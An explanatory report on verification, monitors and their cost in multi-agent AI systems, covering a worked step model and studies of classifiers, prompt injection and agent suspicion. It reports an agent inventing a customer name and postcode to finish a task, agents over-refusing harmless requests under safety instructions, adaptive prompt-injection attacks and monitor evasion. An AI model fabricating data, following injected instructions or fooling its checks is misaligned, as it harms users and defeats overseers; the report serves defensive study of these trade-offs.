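# Verification strength, task success and compute cost in multi-agent AI systems

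## What is checked, how strictly, and what it can cost

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts in steps, through tools or messages, to reach a goal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. Each agent can therefore go wrong on its own, and the others may lack the information to notice. The designer has to decide how much of one agent's work to check before anything else relies on it. Checks stop errors and attacks, but they also reject good work and use computation.

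Suppose a passenger asks an airline to move their booking from Tuesday to Thursday. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work and combines results, hands the change to a subagent, an agent that receives part of the work. The subagent looks up the reservation, picks a Thursday flight and proposes a call to the airline's booking tool. The harness is the software that runs the agents, passes their messages and enforces permissions. It holds the call until a verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier may be another language model, an ordinary program or a cryptographic protocol.

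*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost identical case in a simulated airline, though without a separate orchestrator. The agent proposed a flight change before identifying the customer. The verifier rejected the call and cited the rule. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the change. The same language model acted as planner, actor and verifier under different instructions, so a verifier need not be a separate or better model.

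### Output checks and identity checks

An output check tests what an agent says, proposes or produces. For example, it might test whether the Thursday flight exists and whether the fare allows changes. An identity check tests who or what an agent is, or on whose behalf it acts. It might test whether the instruction came from the orchestrator and whether this passenger asked for it.

Identity checks combine several tests. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates four: identification (telling this agent from a human or another program), authentication (proving that it is the agent it claims to be), authorization (deciding what it may do) and delegation (tying it to the user it acts for). A subagent could be genuine, hold valid credentials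 and have permission to change bookings, and still change a flight that nobody asked it to change.

Language models can also get authentication wrong within a conversation. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that accept a user's claim to be their developer without a credential to support it. The paper distinguishes this from the user gaining authority, because the access control behind the model may still block the request.

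A digital signature can prove which agent sent a message, but not that the message is correct. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order, claiming that a named person approved refunds of up to $200 and that the refund tests passed. The signature is no evidence that the approval or the tests ever happened. It also remains valid if the agent has read a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it (a prompt injection) and is now following them. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital credentials, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025), makes the same distinction. Verification establishes that a credential is authentic and current, and whoever relies on it must then judge its claims by their own rules.

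The reverse also happens. A stranger posing as the passenger might ask for exactly the change the passenger wanted. The flight exists, the fare allows the change, and the reservation ends up in the right state. An output check that covers only the booking passes this result, even though the airline has let a stranger into someone else's account.

The two kinds of check can use the same mechanisms. In Ghosh's protocol, each claim in a message comes with log records as evidence, and the receiver grades the claim proven, unproven or failed. A claim counts as proven only when someone other than the agent wrote the supporting records, so this output check depends on knowing who recorded what. Such designs rely on attestation, which is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a claimed identity or configuration is genuine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the term to permissions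 and authorship, and defines an attestation as a claim that another party can use without taking the issuer's word for it. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attesting the outputs of hosted models, claims less for attestation. It lists truthfulness among the things it does not prove, and says that a malicious issuer's attestation shows only that this issuer signed it.

### The parts of verification strength

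Verification strength has at least four parts: how much the verifier checks, how much evidence it gets, how readily it rejects, and what happens after a rejection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed check in which these are separate settings. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for human approval with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions.

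The first choice is what share of steps to check. The classifier checks shell commands, web fetches and subagent launches, but not file reads, searches or edits inside the project folder. Similarly, an airline could let lookups through unchecked and check only calls that change a reservation.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because hostile instructions tend to arrive there. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, performance on its test of overeager actions fell. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly requested.

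The threshold is how suspicious an action must look before the verifier rejects it. Auto mode uses a quick first stage that is instructed to err toward blocking, then a second stage that reasons about the actions the first one flagged. Both stages receive the same evidence. According to Anthropic, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, based on only 52 cases.

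When a check fails, the harness can log the problem and carry on, warn the next agent, send the work back for a retry, or block it outright. Auto mode combines these responses. It can refuse a task when an agent delegates it, but it only attaches a warning when a subagent returns suspect results. It sends blocked actions back to the agent with a reason, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it turns to a human. Sah and colleagues also set a limit of three, but after three rejections within a turn, their harness let the last proposal through. Under that rule, a verifier can delay an agent that keeps resubmitting but can't stop it, though their runs seldom reached the limit.

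Strict checking helps only if the rule is worth enforcing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into specification (writing the rule), verification (testing whether a plan meets it) and enforcement (acting when it does not). If the airline's written rule omits the fare conditions, stricter verification or enforcement will not add them.

One check can be stricter than another in what it examines but more lenient in how it responds to failure. For example, one verifier might examine every step of the booking change but only log what it finds, while another examines only the final call but blocks it if it fails. Neither is stricter overall, so a study that compares "more" with "less" verification has to state which part it varied. NIST met the same difficulty with human users. According to the *Change Log* for its digital identity guidelines, one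 revision split assurance into components because a login can be strong even when confidence in the claimed identity is low, as when someone logs in securely under a pseudonym. Agencies can now choose a level for each component instead of a single overall level.

A verifier can improve overall and still become less strict in some cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic hardened after the firm Apollo Research attacked it. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

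### Right and wrong verdicts

Any check that accepts or rejects has four possible results. Take 1,000 proposed booking changes, with invented numbers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change is correct | 855 | 45 |
| Change is wrong | 20 | 80 |

The error rate, *e*, is the probability that a step is wrong before any check, here 10%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong steps that the verifier rejects, here 80%. The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct steps that it rejects, here 5%. Even at 5%, false rejections make up 45 of the 125 rejections per 1,000 steps, more than a third, because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. Anthropic's "false positive rate" corresponds to *f*, and its "false negative rate" is 100% minus *d*.

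A task can continue after a rejection. The recovery rate, *r*, is the probability that the agent completes a step correctly after a rejection. Sah and colleagues use the same name for a coarser measure, the success rate of whole tasks that had at least one intervention, so their figures cannot be used directly as values of *r*.

These rates are for individual steps, but the passenger cares about the whole task. Sah and colleagues count a task as a success if the database ends in the state that the task called for. A success is safe if the agent breaks none of the stated rules along the way, and unsafe if it breaks at least one. In one of their retail runs, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent invented the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the task scored as a success, though an unsafe one.

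The safe success rate is the share of all tasks, including blocked ones, that end in safe success. A verifier that blocks everything therefore scores zero, even though it also prevents every unsafe success. If an agent breaks a rule and then fails the task, neither the safe nor the unsafe success rate includes the violation. A full account of harm must also count violations in failed tasks.

### What checking costs

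A call is one invocation of a model. One turn of the conversation can include several calls. For example, when a verifier sends a proposal back and the agent revises it, the system makes at least two more calls, but the passenger sees no new message. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the number of tokens a task uses serves as a measure of its computation.

Token use can grow faster than the number of calls, because a model usually rereads the task history at every call. If the first call reads 1,000 tokens and each call adds 500 to the history, ten calls read 32,500 tokens in total and twenty read 115,000, about three and a half times as many. A verifier adds calls, and its objections lengthen the history that every later call must read. In Sah and colleagues' runs, the verified systems made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls as the plain agent and used 2.0 to 2.8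 times as many tokens, though they also had an added planning step. A verifier that reads only a short extract avoids much of this growth.

Sah and colleagues call the overhead in conversation length and computation a "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues use the same phrase for their finding that blocking most unsafe actions still left few tasks both safe and complete. The overhead and this loss of success can each occur without the other.

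The number of tokens used only loosely determines the price. Providers charge different rates for input and output tokens, and often less for text that the model has recently processed. The provider may also bear the cost itself. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged subscribers on several plans for the classifier's tokens, although its computers still process them.

Elapsed time can change independently of all of these. Running two verifiers side by side doubles the checking calls, but the passenger waits only for the slower one. A human approver uses hardly any tokens but may take an hour. Because an average doesn't show how long the slowest runs take, engineers also report the 95th percentile (P95), the value that only the slowest 5% of runs exceed. Sah and colleagues report P95 for calls and tokens, but not for time. With a verifier, the small open model GLM-4-9B used a median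 of about 81,000 tokens on an airline task, so a budget set at the median would cut off half the runs. The P95 was 355,000 tokens.

With several measures in play, "best" needs care. Here are three invented designs for the booking system.

| Design | Safe success | Unsafe success | Tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: no verifier | 60% | 15% | 30,000 |
| B: check the final call | 70% | 5% | 45,000 |
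| C: check every step | 66% | 1% | 90,000 |

The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design beats on one measure without doing worse on another. On safe success and tokens alone, A and B are on the frontier. C is not, since B has a higher rate of safe success and uses half the tokens. If unsafe success is added as a third measure, C is on the frontier too, because no other design has an unsafe success rate as low as 1%. The frontier does not rank A against B, and the choice between them depends on what a wrong booking costs the airline. The table also slightly disadvantages A, which could have used another 15,000 tokens on a second attempt. A comparison at matched compute, in which every system gets the same budget of tokens, calls or money, would allow for that attempt.

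Anthropic says that its two-stage classifier breaks the trade-off between accuracy and compute, since the compute-heavy reasoning runs only on the few actions that the quick stage flags. That is a fair description of its compute use and false rejections. But the quick stage alone uses less compute and misses fewer dangerous actions, so neither design is better on all three measures.

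## Why a stricter check can lose tasks: a worked model

In the invented booking designs, checking every step completed fewer tasks safely than checking only the final call. The rates *e*, *d*, *f* and *r* are enough to show how that can happen. Treat a task as a chain of *n* steps, all of which must end correctly. Without a verifier, each step does so with probability 1 − e. With a verifier, the agent may get the step right and the verifier may accept it, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − f). Otherwise the verifier may reject the step and the agent may recover. Rejections hit correct steps with probability (1 − e)f and wrong steps with probability ed, and the agent recovers from a share *r* of them all. A checked step therefore ends correctly with probability

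s = (1 − e)(1 − f) + [(1 − e)f + ed]r

If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ.

Suppose a task has twenty steps, with *e* = 0.02, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.03. Without a check, it succeeds 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The verifier rejects 4.54% of steps, made up of 2.94% that were correct and 1.6% that were wrong. If the agent recovers from 90% of rejections, *s* is 0.9915 and the task succeeds 84% of the time. If it recovers from only 20%, *s* is 0.9597 and success drops to 44%. The table also shows what happens to the tasks that don't succeed, assuming that a failed recovery stops the task immediately.

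| Design | Success | Stopped | Uncaught error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No check | 66.8% | 0% | 33.2% |
| Check, r = 0.9 | 84.2% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Check, r = 0.2 | 43.9% | 50.5% | 5.6% |

The verifier prevents most uncaught errors in both cases. When recovery is poor, though, it stops half the tasks to do so.

### The break-even recovery rate

Checking leaves success unchanged when *s* equals 1 − e. Solving for the recovery rate gives

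r = (1 − e)f / [(1 − e)f + ed]

In the example, the break-even recovery rate is 0.0294 / 0.0454, or about 0.65. This is the probability of a false rejection divided by the probability of any rejection, so it equals the share of rejections that are false. Suppose the verifier rejects 100 steps, of which 65 were correct. If the harness had accepted them all, 65 would have ended correctly, so sending them back helps only if more than 65 come back correct.

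That share depends on the agent as well as the verifier. With the same *d* and *f*, an agent that gets 20% of steps wrong needs to recover from only 13% of rejections, while one that gets 0.2% wrong needs to recover from 95%. So a verifier that used to help can start losing tasks when the agent improves. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, similarly concludes that such checking is worthwhile where false citations are common, or where a person later filters out the false alarms. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), about 93% of the errors that agents flagged in their own work were real, which puts the break-even rate at only about 7%. The agents repaired 49% of the real errors they found.

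A recovery rate as low as 0.2 needs explaining, because a fresh, independent attempt would be right 98% of the time and then pass the recheck 97% of the time, making *r* about 0.95. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that keeps making independent attempts until the verifier accepts one. In that model, a false rejection leads to extra calls but can never lose the task. With the rates above, the paper's formula gives 92% success over twenty steps.

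Strict checking therefore loses tasks when the result of a retry depends on the first attempt. The agent may have no other acceptable action to propose, or the verifier may reject the same correct action every time. The first attempt may also have made a change that the agent can't undo. When the agent has other ways to do the task, false rejections can be nearly harmless. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent safety, a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless programming tasks, yet the agents tried other approaches and finished all 50.

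### Adding a second verifier

Suppose the designer adds a second verifier with the same rates, and the harness rejects a step if either verifier objects. If the two make their mistakes independently, detection rises from 80% to 96%, false rejections rise from 3% to 5.9%, and the break-even recovery rate rises from 0.65 to 0.75. At r = 0.9, task success stays at 84%, because the extra false rejections cancel out the extra catches. At r = 0.2, task success falls from 44% to 28%. Under the independent retries that Zhao and colleagues assume, the same second verifier would raise success from 92% to 98%, while adding about one more call per step.

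The second verifier may miss the same errors as the first. If it catches nothing new but adds its own false rejections, success at r = 0.9 drops from 84% to 80%. This is a real risk when both verifiers are the same model, or when the verifier is the model that did the work.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, reports a small test of this on a spreadsheet agent sold by his company. A separate model trained for checking rescued 6 of 400 tasks that would otherwise have failed. The model that had edited the spreadsheet rescued only 2 when it did the checking. A separate checker plausibly helps more, but a difference of four tasks can't establish how much more.

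### When a check pays

Each step takes one call to act and one to check. If a rejection leads to one retry and one recheck, the average is 2 + 2 × 0.0454, or about 2.09 calls per step. Rejections add only 0.09 calls per step, so most of the extra calls come from checking steps the verifier then accepts. *The Price of Safety* (2026) makes the same point about defending an agent's memory against attacks, where the defence has to process every message even though attacks are rare.

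Checking less often can reduce the compute used. Zhao and colleagues consider a perfect verifier that inspects the work every *k* steps and sends the agent back to the last accepted point if it finds an error. Frequent checks waste calls on correct work, but the agent has to redo more steps after an error if checks are far apart. When errors are rare, the best interval is roughly √(c/e) steps, where c is the number of calls per check and e is the error rate. For e = 0.02 and a check that takes one call, their exact formula gives an interval of six or seven steps. Checking every fifth step of a twenty-step task then takes about 27 calls, compared with 41 for checking every step.

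In a test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic chains, the model's error rate was 4.9% per step, and the rule called for a check every four steps. One chain in 100 failed, and the average number of calls matched the forecast of 25.2. However, the verifier was an ordinary program that never made a mistake, and an agent can redo arithmetic more easily than it can reverse a refund.

Calls and success are still not enough to decide whether a check is worth having, because an uncaught error may do more damage than an unfinished task. Let *V* be the value of a completed task, *H* the harm from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of checking, all in the same units. For a task of one step, the unchecked agent is worth (1 − e)V − eH on average. With the check it is worth sV − e(1 − d)H − c. The check pays when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

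ed(H + rV) > (1 − e)f(1 − r)V + c

On the left, catching an error avoids the harm and also gains *V* if the agent recovers. On the right, each false rejection without a recovery loses *V*, and every step uses compute worth *c*. The rule assumes that a stopped task does no harm beyond the lost value.

With r = 0.2, and ignoring the compute used for checking, the check is worth keeping when *H* exceeds about 1.27V. The airline should therefore keep it if a wrong booking costs more than about 1.27 times what a correct one earns, even though the check lowers success. For the twenty-step task in the table, if an uncaught error does its harm once, the threshold falls to about 0.83V, because stopping a task early prevents later mistakes.

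The same inequality applies to a stricter check if *d*, *f* and *c* are replaced by their increases. At *r* = 0.2, the second independent verifier is worth adding only if *H* exceeds about 6.9*V*, even if running it takes no compute. Adding the second verifier may therefore be a mistake even when the first is well worth having.

### Where the assumptions fail

Multiplying the steps' success rates as if the steps were independent predicts task success well for some tasks and very poorly for others. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic chains, the measured error rate implied that 45% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did. Even there, error rates varied sharply between points in the chain, so a single *e* did not describe the data well.

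*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long sequences of dependent calls to software services and finds a much larger gap between predicted and actual success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individually tested segments, which implies about 35% success over twenty segments if failures are independent. It achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which skips some intermediate checks in the long tasks. The paper's other explanation is that a model that handles the early segments of a workflow tends to handle the later ones too.

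*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that once an agent has made an error in a run, it becomes more likely to make another. It recommends a model in which the error rate depends on what has already happened in the run. This is compatible with the result from *APIFlow-Bench*. If errors cluster, more runs finish without any error than if errors were independent, for the same average error rate.

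Clustering also means that one verifier can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Suppose half the tasks have an error rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 3.8%, so that the average is still 2%. The break-even recovery rates are then 0.95 and 0.49. For an agent that recovers from 70% of rejections, the verifier lowers success on the easy tasks and raises it on the hard ones. The break-even rate of 0.65 at the average error rate does not show this difference. A designer who could tell the two groups apart would do better to check only the hard tasks.

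The single recovery rate is another simplification, because fixing a wrong step is a different problem from defending a correct one against a mistaken objection. Dastidar's model has separate rates for the chance that the agent fixes a real error after a rejection and the chance that it damages correct work after a false rejection. Checking then raises success if caught errors times the fix rate exceed false rejections times the damage rate. In the worked example, an agent that fixes half the caught errors can damage up to 27% of the correct steps the verifier sends back before checking lowers success. The formula for *s* is the special case in which correct and wrong steps are equally likely to come back correct. In Dastidar's spreadsheet tests, the verifier caught only about 20% of errors, but the agent fixed about three quarters of those and damaged no correct work that he observed, so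 even this weak check helped a little.

Repeated rejections make the damage rate more important. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows a plan through several rounds of repair. If a repair fixes a wrong plan with probability α and damages a correct one with probability β, repeated repairs push the share of correct plans toward α/(α + β). With a fix rate of 50% and a damage rate of 10%, the share approaches 83%. A plan that is already more than 83% likely to be correct is therefore better left unrepaired.

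Wu and colleagues measured damage rates as high as 94% in some runs. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics problems, stopping when further repair looked harmful gave an accuracy 60.6 percentage points higher than always making five repairs. They also warn against using the verifier's pass rate to decide when to stop, because if the verifier's error rates drift, it can accept more and more plans while fewer of them are correct.

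Rejections can also use up turns that the agent needs for other problems. In Sah and colleagues' customer service runs, 21.3% of episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded, compared with 7.7% of episodes with both. Some of that difference may exist because harder tasks lead to more rejections and more tool errors.

Attackers cause a more serious problem, because they can change *e* and *d* in response to the check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that an attacker can supply a false context in which a harmful request looks like a legitimate one, so a defender who blocks the harmful request must also block the legitimate one. In the step model, *d* then equals *f* for those requests, so the check does no better than rejecting steps at random, and the break-even recovery rate rises to 1 − *e*.

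They also built an attack program that kept revising the false context it gave to an email assistant. The program succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks. A detection rate measured on known attacks may therefore be a poor estimate of *d* once attackers have studied the verifier.

Some defences lower success without rejecting anything. *ORBIT* tested one in which a separate model reads untrusted tool results and passes the main agent a summary. With this design, the share of multi-part programming tasks that agents resolved fell by 9.2 percentage points, because the summaries left out information the main agent needed. In the step model, such a defence raises *e*, so measuring only its false rejections would miss the drop in success.

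### Formal accounts of the security-utility trade-off

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, noting that security constraints can make a system less useful. They name a second trade-off, between incompatible security requirements, which the step model does not cover. They add that an agent that has to suspect every teammate may do best by refusing to cooperate at all. A verifier's false-rejection rate would not include that loss, because it comes from how agents respond to suspicion.

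More formal accounts usually start from a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) considers a monitor that blocks an action when its estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold traces a curve of security against utility. Security is the share of violations that the monitor blocks, which is *d*, and utility is the share of blocks that are justified, which is one minus the break-even recovery rate. When utility is high, agents therefore need to recover from only a small share of rejections for the check to break even. In the paper, a method that assumed independence when estimating risk never blocked too much, but it consistently underestimated the worst case and let violations through.

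*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a risk budget for a workflow of several steps. A larger budget lets through more steps, both harmless and dangerous. Unlike the step model, this approach can respond to a series of actions that each look acceptable but together carry too much risk.

Curves of this kind show which combinations are possible, but choosing among them requires deciding how bad each of the two mistakes is. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public safety work, gives each scenario one penalty for missing a real emergency and another for acting without good reason. The step model counts a stopped task only as a loss of *V*. That may be fair for a flight change, but an emergency dispatcher that refuses a genuine call also causes harm. To cover such cases, the rule for when a check is worthwhile would need to add that harm to *V* on its right-hand side.

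Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, come closest to that rule. They add the value of extra successes to the losses avoided by catching wrong results, then subtract the added cost. Solving for the loss gives a break-even value of the same form as the threshold for *H*. Unlike that rule, their formula doesn't account for false rejections, because they count a correct result as a success even when the verifier withholds it.

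Their data from simulated retail tasks allow a correction. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. If withholding a correct result loses *V*, the verifier is worth using when the loss from a wrong result exceeds about 0.19*V* (16/83 of *V*) plus a checking cost of less than one cent. The threshold is low because the agents were wrong more often than right.

Only 16 of the 99 rejections were false, so retrying the rejected tasks would also have raised success if more than 16% of the retries worked. But this verifier ran after the agent had finished, when refunds and cancellations might already have gone through. A rejection could keep the system from reporting a false success, but it couldn't reverse a refund or cancellation.

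### Costly inspection

Economists have long studied a related problem, in which someone who delegates work must pay to inspect it. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) considers a principal who can accept an agent's proposal, pay to inspect it, or skip delegation and inspect the options herself. Without inspection, an agent that misreports the value of its proposal can leave her with an arbitrarily bad result. The step model leaves out the option of not using the agent.

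*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models the choice of how strong a check to buy. A stronger check is worth buying if its added cost is no more than the probability that it prevents an error the weaker check would have missed, multiplied by the loss from that error. This resembles the step model's rule for extra strictness, but it leaves out false rejections and failed recoveries, so stricter checking in this model can waste money but can't lose tasks.

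It treats chains in more detail because errors pass from one agent to the next. If each agent introduces an error 2% of the time and the check removes 80% of inherited errors, about 2.5% of outputs are wrong in the long run. With no checks, errors accumulate until every output is wrong. Better checks at one stage also leave fewer errors for the next stage to catch, so a designer has to compare the cost of whole chains rather than evaluate each check separately.

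In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principal commits in advance to inspecting a random share of the work, such as 10% of the software modules that pass a first test. She can inspect less often and keep the agent's incentives the same by paying proportionally more when she does inspect. At the extreme, she would offer a huge payment that the agent has almost no chance of receiving. No real budget could cover that payment, and no cautious agent would accept those terms.

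The step model keeps *e* fixed, but random inspection can also change how often the agent errs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay for verification, such as hidden software tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that only appears to work. More intensive verification weakens the agent's incentive to optimize for the score, but its cost rises with the square of the intensity. If checking lowers *e* in this way, comparing a verifier's catches with its false rejections understates its value, because the comparison omits the errors that checking deters.

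*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies a game between an agent that solves problems and an auditor that chooses whether to check its work. In this game, a larger penalty for the agent makes the auditor check less often. It doesn't change how often the agent behaves well, because that depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

In a simplified version of the model without false rejections, an auditor mixes checking with not checking only when the two are equally worthwhile, which happens when edH = c. The error rate then settles at c/(dH), so lowering the cost of a check, c, reduces errors. A harsher penalty does not, because the error rate doesn't depend on the penalty. This result applies only to agents that respond to the chance of being caught. An agent that misreads a fare rule, for example, will make the same mistake however often the airline audits it.

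## Agents told to distrust messages: a simulated chemistry laboratory

A designer can tell every agent to be suspicious of the messages it receives, instead of adding a separate verifier. Each agent then decides whether a request is safe to act on. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this improves security and how much it reduces cooperation.

Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents work together on shared goals. An attacker sends a malicious message to one agent to corrupt the others. The attack depends on that agent passing the instruction on and other agents accepting it. For each defence, the researchers ran 36 simulations with each of five models from 2023 and 2024, or 180 in total. Robustness is the share of simulations in which the laboratory resisted the attack.

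### Instructions and false memories

The study compares two ways of making agents suspicious. One is a safety instruction, a general warning that the agent reads before it acts. The other is a false memory, an invented entry in the agent's history in which it received a bad request and handled it safely. Peigné and colleagues call these false memories vaccines. Both defences have a passive version, in which the agent doesn't comply with a bad request, and an active version, in which it also works against the request.

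A separate test measured cooperation as the share of harmless but unusual requests that agents accepted. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Defence | Robustness | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 42 of 180 simulations. The two instructions cut that to 23 and 22, but they also reduced acceptance of harmless requests, by 35 percentage points with the passive instruction and 26 with the active one. In the step model's terms, the instructions raised both detection and false rejections.

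The memories did not have this drawback. With the active memory, the attack succeeded in 18 simulations, and agents accepted slightly more harmless requests than they did without a defence. On these averages, the active memory scores highest on both measures, so it is the only design on the Pareto frontier.

According to the paper's abstract, the four defences as a group tend to reduce collaboration. Acceptance averages 72% across the four, 15 points below the undefended figure, but the instructions account for the whole of that fall. The averages therefore support a trade-off between security and cooperation for instructions but not for memories.

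Averages also hide large differences between models. With a safety instruction, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. That drop accounts for 15 points of the average fall under that instruction, though the other four models still lost at least 14 points on average. For the older GPT-3.5, instructions lowered robustness. A warning that makes one model refuse most harmless requests can therefore leave another no safer, and a designer can't tell from the wording how strict the resulting check will be.

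*Multi-Agent Security Tax* reports no significance tests, so the intervals here are this report's estimates, which assume that the 180 simulations per defence are independent. The active memory's gain in robustness has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 21 points. The passive memory's interval is about −2 to 15 points, so it may have had no effect. The active memory and the active instruction differ by four simulations, which is far too few to rank them. For a single model, one simulation changes robustness by almost three points.

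The fall in acceptance under the instructions is much too large to be chance in that sense, but it was measured with only six distinct requests. The paper gives a total of 5,400 planned trials, although the design it describes (30 agents, five models, five conditions and six requests) comes to 4,500. Whichever total is right, six requests are a small sample of the odd things one laboratory agent might ask of another. GPT-4o's 16.7% is one in six, so it could come from a model that always accepted one request and always refused the other five.

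Memories reduced cooperation less than instructions did, plausibly because a general warning doesn't specify which requests to refuse. An agent given only the warning may therefore refuse a request just because it is unusual. A memory contains an example of a bad request, which the agent can compare with new ones. If this explanation is right, memories should protect less well against attacks that look nothing like the example. The laboratory experiment can't test this because it covers only one type of harm.

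### Limits of the experiment

The cooperation test is a proxy for task success, since it measures whether an agent accepts a request, not whether the laboratory finishes its research. It also used a different set-up from the attacks. For both reasons, the two columns of the table can't be combined into a safe success rate.

The proxy could be wrong in either direction. The harmless requests resembled toxicology work, which is close to what a cautious agent in a chemistry laboratory ought to question, so the instruction would probably cause fewer refusals of ordinary requests. But even rare refusals add up over a long task. If one message in twenty is unusual, a task needs twenty messages, and ordinary messages go through as before, the passive instruction would cause at least one additional refusal in about 30% of tasks. Whether those tasks fail depends on what the agents do next, which the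 cooperation test doesn't measure because it stops at the refusal.

Peigné and colleagues did not measure compute either. The instructions and memories probably add little compute directly, since they add text but no extra calls. A 100-token warning included in each of twenty calls adds 2,000 tokens. Refusals could add more than that if agents send further messages to argue about them or look for another way to do the task.

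The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest model dates from 2024. This type of attack may also have become easier to stop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2026 finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. It also cites a version of the attack that works through subliminal associations and would be much harder to filter. A warning or a remembered example would not help much against that version, because the messages don't look suspicious.

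Later studies of instructions report better results, though they measure different things. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, found that explicit warnings lowered attack success for most models and most types of risk, but unevenly. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) told agents they could quit a task when it looked risky or ambiguous, which improved safety substantially and barely reduced helpfulness. Permission to quit may work better than a general order to be suspicious, but the study didn't compare the two in a shared laboratory.

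### How agents divide the work

The chemistry laboratory also used only one arrangement of agents. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied the arrangement and added no defences. They took three existing tests of whether a single agent will carry out a malicious user's request and adapted them for teams. They also gave the teams legitimate tasks, so each design has separate scores for harm and performance.

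In the browser test, GPT-4o working alone completed 10% of the harmful tasks. In a star arrangement, where an orchestrator assigns work to subagents that don't communicate with each other, the rate depended on how the orchestrator split the task. It was 5% with one subagent carrying out the plan and 38% with two specialists that each had some of the browser tools. The two-specialist design succeeded on 95% of legitimate tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a developer who looked only at performance would have preferred the more dangerous design.

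Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to fragmentation. A specialist told to fill in one field doesn't see that the finished email asks someone for their social security number. It would need to be suspicious, but it has too little evidence to tell a harmful request from an ordinary one. The opposite problem occurred in the chemistry laboratory, where agents with a safety instruction refused harmless requests.

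The browser test had 42 legitimate tasks and 100 harmful ones. In a mesh, where agents communicate directly and each one knows the goal, harmful completion was only 7%, but success on legitimate tasks fell to 81%. When the mesh agents also shared their full history, success recovered to 98% and harmful completion was 8%, which is at least as good as the single agent on both measures.

The same arrangements ranked differently in other environments. When the task was to write malware, the riskiest design was a chain in which each agent works on the previous one's output. It completed 42.5% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for a single agent, 17.5% for the star and 20.6% for the mesh. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a malicious request looks like an ordinary specification after passing through a design stage. Sharing the full history lowered harmful completion in the mesh but raised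 it in the star. The third environment, desktop computer use, can't be used to test for a trade-off because the teams completed none of the legitimate tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, also concludes that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, protocols and roles.

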